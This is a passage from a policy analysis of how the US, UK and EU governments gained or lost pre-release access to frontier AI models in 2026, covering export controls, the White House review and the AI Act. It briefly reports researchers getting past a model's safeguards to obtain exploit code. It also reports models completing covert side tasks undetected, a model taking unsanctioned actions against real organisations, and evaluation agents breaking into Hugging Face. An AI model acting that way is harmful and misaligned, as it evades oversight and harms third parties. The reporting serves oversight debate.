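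Fear of leaks probably contributed too. In October OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the remaining staff may well be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

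None of these promises gives a government more access, and OpenAI's narrower terms do not reduce it. The embedded evaluators are private organisations that the companies selected, without access to the classified knowledge that government testers can use. They may still affect government testing. A company that gets expert findings and public credit from METR has less to gain from UK AISI, which lowers b. But a company that has prepared secure rooms and disclosure rules for one group of outsiders can admit another more cheaply, which lowers c. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger.

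A company can expand access for private evaluators while withholding a model from government testers. In September 2026, Anthropic promised private evaluators nearly the access of an employee, but it reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 that month without giving it to UK AISI. The White House had asked developers that month to hold new models back from the British. Such a request can give a company a reason not to share, even if it would otherwise gain from sharing.

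## The American review: voluntary in law, backed by pressure

A developer's home government can push it to share a model or to withhold it. In 2023 the Biden administration ordered American developers to report on their most powerful models, and in 2026 the Trump administration asked them to share the models themselves. Developers may legally refuse, but within two weeks of the request officials showed that they could take a model off the market.

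### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He based its compulsory part on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the commerce secretary to require "information, reports, or records" from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, by finding and exploiting software flaws, or by evading human control. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training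 data were mainly biological sequences.

A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its red-team tests. It did not have to let an official use the model. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the company had to report only the tests it had run on the listed dangers, so a company that did less testing had less to report.

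The duty lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not need Congress, because the duty came from an order rather than a new statute. The Defense Production Act did not end with the order, so a later president could try to use it the same way, and the next president could undo that just as quickly.

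### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his own order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological edge, according to Newsday (2026). The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30.

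The review, set out in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), must develop the benchmark and choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

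Publishing such a test would let developers train their models on it and could show hostile governments which abilities worry the Americans most. But keeping it secret means that a developer cannot work out whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot check that the NSA treated two rivals alike. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* counts the classified benchmark among the order's main faults. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials.

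The benchmark also measures only cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. Biden's definition would have included it.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. It can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it "to other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

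Many summaries, including Newsday's, say instead that the government gets the model up to 30 days before its *public* release. The difference matters because developers now often release their strongest models in stages. If a company gave a model to its partners three weeks before everyone else, the government's review could begin as early as 51 days before the public launch. RUSI correctly describes the clause as giving the American government a preview before anyone else.

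Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that allowed only two would still be acting within the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to find the risks, that major developers may decline to take part, and that officials may define covered models too narrowly.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws and provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as a licensing power, but ten days later they found one in export law.

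### The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

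The directive was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued it without a review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the rules did not require such a review.

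Commerce acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company repeated the work with older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and that these models could find the same vulnerabilities and all of them could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and several were on sale, so someone with the Amazon report could check the claim. Kessler told Congress, without giving details, that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

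The legal basis was doubtful. Export law plainly covers sending someone controlled technology or source code, but a person who questions Fable 5 receives only answers, not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had concluded in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS had none. One of the regulations Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

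Commerce could reply that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can ask it an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The same regulations let a company show a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

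This uncertainty did little to help Anthropic, which complied the same day. A court may take months to rule, and a company loses business as soon as its best product goes offline. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government, UK AISI and private testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards, so the restriction can't have been a penalty for keeping officials out. Anthropic still lost the right to sell the model three days after its release, which shows that full cooperation before a release doesn't guarantee that a developer can keep selling its model.

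The controls ended after further cooperation between Anthropic and the government. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Mythos 5 to go to certain trusted partners, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic announced that it would give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered technical staff and a large amount of computing power to help with the testing.

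These offers would give testers deeper access than the published memoranda do. Anthropic described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not say that Commerce had demanded them. The offers may have been part of a bargain, or Anthropic may have wanted to repair relations with an important regulator and customer. In either case, 18 days of restrictions probably had more effect on the company than two years of polite requests.

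### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed, though Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release.

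No one has identified anything that made the request legally binding. OpenAI may have complied partly because it had just seen Anthropic's models disappear. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic directive, and that the officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay even without that directive.

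Kessler's testimony to Congress in July is better evidence of pressure, because a senior official publicly linked the voluntary review to a compulsory power. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

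Officials also became more involved in choosing partners. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities of the kind the June order had called for. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that the programme would also decide which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* described this as having already happened. Quartz (2026) wrote more carefully that the administration "is moving to" take control. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had gone from helping to choose partners, as the order provides, to approving them.

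### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and said they did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed, mostly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day.

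By that account, the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks, but doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or national security risks. Its scope is broader than the order's because a national security risk need not involve hacking, but narrower because the order did not exclude open models. The framework reportedly states that it places no restriction on open models after their release.

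Leaving open models out has some logic. The government can put pressure on a company that controls its model and can switch it off, but it has little leverage once anyone can download the weights. But the exclusion means the review misses the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, as Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. American companies with open models are spared the review, yet they worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

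Companies were told to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers learn more about what customers will get when they examine a nearly finished model, and earlier tests often revealed too little about this. Testing late also leaves developers less time to fix problems, unless they postpone the launch.

The reported security rules may be the most demanding part of the review. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. Developers use unreleased models heavily for their own research, so a month without one would set a company back far more than answering testers' questions. Limiting access would also address the danger that a model does damage while only its developer is using it, which testing before release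 usually misses. In July, agents running inside OpenAI's own evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

The framework was voluntary, but its secrecy made it harder to join. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported an industry worry that companies outside the meeting would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, a coalition that included the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that Congress needed it to write its own rules (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

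### Is it licensing?

A White House official told CNBC that companies take part in the review voluntarily and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and says it looks more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did.

The official was right about the order, because a developer that ignores section 3 and releases a covered model commits no offence under it. But although the White House rejects the word "approve", Commerce Secretary Lutnick used it when the controls on Fable 5 ended. He posted that his officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. And for 18 days in June, Anthropic legally needed a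 licence before a foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Thierer's charge therefore fits the few companies that sell closed frontier models around the world. It fits other developers badly, since Axios' sources expected many with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. He is also right that the arrangement is arbitrary, at least compared with ordinary licensing, where applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government now makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

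The developers are less hostile to regulation than Thierer. An Axios *Scoop* (2026) of 27 June reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a codified process instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. A company that expects officials to intervene anyway has good reason to prefer rules it can plan around.

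Pressure works quickly as a form of oversight, but it depends on what officials want at the time. It could weaken if a court decided that remote access is not an export, or if the administration lost interest, since it wants American companies to win as well as to be careful. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July with scores close to the best American ones, David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier in the year, wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race". If that view prevailed, companies could still share their models with government testers, but they would have less to fear if they refused.

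### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Besides the outside auditor mentioned earlier, it provides for internal controls and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and that Trump called it "morally binding". None of its reported terms gives a government tester access to a model. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that more than a month after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

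The accord cannot compel a company to report security incidents either. Nor can the June order, which set up its clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with the industry. Any requirement to report incidents would need a basis in some other law. The nearest precedent is Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, which covered reports on training, weights and tests, but not incidents as such.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The White House has said the force is meant to keep the United States ahead, and has separately asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks. It has not announced any power for the force to demand a model. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated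 Press that the appointments treat model safety as a national security matter for officials to settle in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His description also fits the classified benchmark and the unpublished framework.

### CAISI's independence

CAISI, the body with the most experience of testing unreleased models for the American government, has a modest role under the June order. The NSA director designates covered models, and the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, is only one of several officials whom the responsible agencies consult. BGR Group notes that the May draft had left Commerce out of the consultation.

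The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent director. The last one had resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST was doing both jobs. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials revealed the request that the centre's officials report informally to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

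Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Scientists in a standards agency could publish an awkward result without first consulting the president's staff, even though the centre was never strictly independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. An informal reporting line also leaves few records of who asked for a change. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set national standards.

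Others think the centre could gain from being closer to Trump. It might become more prominent and get more money, and its staff might be heard before a decision instead of after it. The events of June give this view some support. If CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards was as favourable as Anthropic says, it would have been useful for Lutnick to have it on 12 June, before he signed the letter.

Both sides could be right, because a testing body can gain influence inside a government while the public learns less from it. So far, there is stronger evidence that the public is learning less than that the centre has gained influence. The centre has been silent, but its silence probably began before the new reporting arrangement, so it may have another cause, such as staff departures. No one has shown that an official changed a finding. By early November, the hoped-for influence had not brought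 the centre a permanent director or a larger budget, even though OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had asked policymakers to give it more money.

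## How Washington interrupted British access in 2026

For most of 2026, UK AISI probably had better access to American models than any other foreign testing body. In April it was the only non-American organisation that Anthropic allowed to assess the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the think tank CEPA. In June, according to Hansard, a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. In July Anthropic included the institute's cyber tests in its safety report on Claude Opus 5. In September Anthropic launched a model that the institute had not seen, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from it.

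### Two launches in one week

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

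*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's decision not to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release caused concern in Whitehall. The report's sources were anonymous, but the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee later that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*).

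De Zoete explained who was left out but not why. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic could have told the institute that no foreigner had the model without giving the reason.

His letter probably went to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, which had its own difficulties with the institute. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and still had no suitable date (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He did not mention Mythos 5.1, so he may not yet have known about the missed test.

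The institute could still use Fable 5.1 from launch day, like any other customer. The two models have the same weights, so this could teach it something about Mythos 5.1, but Fable 5.1's safeguards would block many of the cyber and biological tests that the institute exists to run. Anthropic's own findings suggest that the missed test mattered. The company reported that the model had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected.

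A later test could answer many of the same questions, but too late to change the safeguards before launch. Ticong notes that such changes had been part of the institute's earlier work with Anthropic. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, early versions of safeguards, and internal security information. It said their findings had led it to change its defences.

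OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, and UK AISI had tested Astra beforehand. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that De Zoete cited that test in his letter as evidence that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. This was accurate, but a few months earlier the institute would not have needed to limit the claim to "some" models.

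### The September request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

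The British official's confirmation makes it very likely that Washington made such a request, because the British government was trying to play the matter down and had no obvious reason to invent a setback. Nobody has published the request, so its date, its exact wording and the models it covered remain uncertain.

The senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This concern is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because its testers may also learn how to attack systems that nobody has fixed yet. The official also gave a broader reason: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

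The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. It could still be true if American officials had finished reviewing each model first. The policy would then have set the order of testing, allowing Britain to test after the United States.

But if the British go second, they may not get to test a model at all before its release. Suppose a developer has a model ready for testers 30 days before launch. If the American review takes 10 days, the British have 20 days left. If it takes the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, they have none unless the developer postpones the launch.

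The report came at an awkward time for Britain, two days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump in New York. Burnham was visiting the United Nations, where he proposed a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety. The government responded that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether the companies were still sharing unreleased models. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, as The Indian Express noted in October.

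### The reversal and the evidence for it

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters, in an account carried by The Straits Times, wrote that American developers could again give UK AISI early access "without running afoul" of the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Nobody has published the new terms, so outsiders don't know whether Washington dropped the idea of reviewing models first or only agreed to let the British test at the same time.

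Narayan confirmed the result in a speech at Imperial College London the next day. He said the government had been working with the Americans and the developers to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release, wording that let him announce a success without admitting that access had been interrupted.

Narayan named only one model the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. News reports of the September request had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so his example was weak evidence that the two companies had resumed sharing. Stronger evidence for OpenAI came on 1 December, when UK AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the institute had tested a version from before the model's mid-November release. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had the model with its safeguards disabled, so OpenAI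 was again giving them something ordinary customers could not get. TRT Haber reports that the prime minister received the findings before publication.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. Its joint work with UK AISI published on 23 October was about Mythos 5, which the institute already had before the interruption. They were evidently still cooperating, but neither appears to have announced a test of an unreleased Anthropic model since Mythos 5.1.

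### Which models UK AISI missed

UK AISI's director has acknowledged missing only one model, Mythos 5.1. The others most often mentioned are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Kelly connects these three with the White House's request, but neither company confirmed to him that it had withheld them.

The dates make the claim harder to assess. Politico published its story two days after the launches, when the public could already use the models. If the request stopped UK AISI from testing them before release, the White House must have made it before 22 September. A later request could have affected only special access, such as access to versions with fewer safeguards, and would not explain why the institute missed testing before release.

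The table shows the position in early December. "None known" means that there is no known public account of such a test, and UK AISI does not announce all its work.

| Model | Release | UK AISI testing before release | Later UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to American organisations only | None, as its director acknowledged | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Further cyber tests published 1 December |
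| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld, but unconfirmed | None known |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld, but unconfirmed | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes, according to OpenAI | Not needed to establish access |

The length of the interruption is equally uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. Officials must have made their request before Politico reported it, and they may have withdrawn it some days before the Telegraph found out. If the decision on Mythos 5.1 was part of the same policy, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, from 1 September to 11 October.

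Counting days also understates what a testing body loses. A developer launches a model only once, so a tester who misses the weeks before launch cannot make them up when relations improve. A 17-day interruption would do little harm if no models launched during it, but even three days could prevent the institute from testing an important model before its launch.

### Anthropic's choice or Washington's

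Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left UK AISI out, and it declined to comment on Politico's story, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the White House's request. That is possible, but nobody has established that officials made the request before Mythos 5.1 launched. Politico reported it 23 days after the launch.

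Some evidence suggests that Anthropic made its own decision. When the American government allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 in June, it at first restored access only for a set of American organisations. UK AISI was nevertheless running Mythos 5 in late July, so a rule limiting a model to American organisations had not previously kept the institute out. Ticong reasonably asks why Mythos 5.1 was different. OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra in the same week, which also counts against a complete American ban.

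Anthropic itself might have been reluctant to give UK AISI an even more capable model so soon after the institute's July exercise, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations while it improved its controls. But similar American organisations reportedly did get Mythos 5.1, so a general worry about outside testing can't be the whole explanation. That worry might be enough to explain the difference if the American organisations were testing less dangerous capabilities. METR, for instance, examined the model's ability to do AI research.

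Anthropic's launch announcement suggests American influence, because the company would have had little need to coordinate its choice of foreign partners with the US government if it had been entirely free to choose them. If The Next Web was right about the Gold Eagle programme, Anthropic also needed official approval to add partners, though it is unclear whether a government testing body counts as a partner. In any case, after the June export restrictions, a cautious company would probably have asked Washington before giving a more capable model to a foreign government.

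Anthropic most likely made the decision within limits it believed Washington had set. No known order prohibited the company from sharing Mythos 5.1 with the British, so obeying an informal request was still a choice. But the company might not have made that choice without the request.

This explanation does not easily account for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have got through the American review sooner, or officials may have applied their policy inconsistently. If Washington was the main obstacle for Anthropic, the company would probably also have given UK AISI Mythos 5.1 soon after the October reversal. No one has announced that it did, though a private test could easily have taken place.

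### How a third party can interrupt an agreement

An agreement between a developer and a testing body can fail even if both still want it, because a government outside the agreement may control something the developer values more. According to enikos.gr, the September request meant the two companies had to either deny UK AISI access to their models or risk displeasing the White House.

It may take little pressure to interrupt access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer expects a net benefit of 6 from sharing a model with UK AISI. It also sees a 10% chance that sharing the model against the White House's wishes would lead to restrictions, causing a loss of 100. The expected loss is 10, so the developer withholds the model. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected loss is 5 and the developer resumes sharing. Access can therefore stop and restart without any change to the agreement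 or to either party's opinion of it.

Companies had seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could restrict a model, so officials did not need to threaten anyone in September. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already called the administration's approach to controlling these models volatile. Volatility strengthens an informal request because a company that cannot predict the punishment for refusing has more reason to comply.

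Britain had only non-binding memoranda to counter the American request. The request was also hard to challenge because it was informal. A company can ask a court to review a formal order, but it is much harder to sue over a suggestion it has chosen to follow.

Other countries have the same problem. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reported that delegates from national testing bodies who met in Seoul after the June restrictions wanted the American government to share relevant information earlier, before it took similar actions. Advance warning would have helped UK AISI plan its work in September, but it would not have given the institute access to the models.

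### The part played by diplomacy

The British government credits diplomacy for the reversal. Narayan cited discussions at the UN General Assembly and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. NDTV Profit reports that he said the King's meeting helped ministers and technology executives talk and secured the breakthrough. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain.

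These accounts come mainly from the British side, which had good reason to claim credit. American agencies might have finished reviewing the models that concerned them. The administration may also have been changing its general attitude, since its new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Still, the reported reversal was specifically about British access, and the end of a routine review would not normally require a change of policy. Diplomacy probably made a difference, though it is impossible to say how much.

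The main advantage of persuasion was speed. Parliament could not have passed a law in the few weeks between the request and the reversal, and a British law could not by itself have changed the White House's decision. But Britain relied on persuading particular people, and it may have to persuade them again, or their successors. A country with a less famous testing body and no king to invite the executives might not have succeeded.

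Narayan gave his warning about the "permanence of any outcome" when Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was. He added that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. The warning deserves more weight than his confidence, because a minister announcing a success has little to gain by saying it might not last.

### If Britain had had an access law

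If Britain had already had a law on 1 September entitling UK AISI to test frontier models before release, with a fine for refusal, a company facing only an informal American request would have had a stronger reason to share its model. In the example above, sharing the model carried an expected loss of 10 and a benefit of 6, so a fine of more than 4 would have reversed the developer's decision to withhold it. The developer could also have told the White House that British law required it to share the model, which might have made retaliation less likely.

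The law would have been much less useful against a binding American order. If disobeying the order were certain to cost the developer 100, the British fine would have to exceed 94 to change its decision. A company with most of its staff and computers in the United States would almost certainly obey its home government and pay the British fine. Britain could then ban the company's products, but British businesses and public services would lose access to them. Legislation of the kind now under discussion in London would therefore make an American interruption harder, but not impossible.

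The wording of the law would also have mattered. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a duty that applied only to products on the British market might have missed it. Fable 5.1 was generally available and had the same weights, so a law covering the underlying model would have reached both versions and could have entitled testers to the less protected one.

As reported, though, the White House wanted American officials to test the models first, not to keep them from Britain permanently. A British law with a minimum testing period could have accommodated that. If the American review took 30 days and the law guaranteed UK AISI another 14, a developer could satisfy both governments by waiting 44 days before release. The delay would give the developer a strong reason to ask Washington to let UK AISI test at the same time as American officials.

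## The European Union's legal power to evaluate models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had a legal right to examine the most capable general-purpose models, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has similar powers. But the right is clearest for models already on the EU market, and by early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used it.

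### Which models the strictest rules cover

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Every such developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation, unless its model is exempt as an open-source model without systemic risk. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. This risk is specific to the most capable models, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The risk could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to things such as public health and security.

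Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, one-tenth of the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. This is a crude measure because it shows how much computation went into a model but not what the model can do. The European Commission can therefore add models below the threshold, using criteria that it says include test results, the number of users and access to tools. Unlike the classified American benchmark, these criteria are public and not limited to hacking.

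A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they can often know this before training ends. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before its launch, whereas the published British memoranda do not require developers to give notice. The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models. A complete list would show how many models governments might have tested, which is one of the figures missing from the voluntary schemes.

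### The developer's own tests and the code of practice

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its own systemic-risk model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the evaluation should happen in particular before the model first goes on the market. Under the recitals, the developer may use internal or independent outside testers "as appropriate".

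Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out the Act's duties in more detail, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

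Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a general framework for managing systemic risks and then a report on each model. The model report describes the tests and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version by then and the full one up to 15 business days after launch. The developer does not have to wait for the office's opinion before launching.

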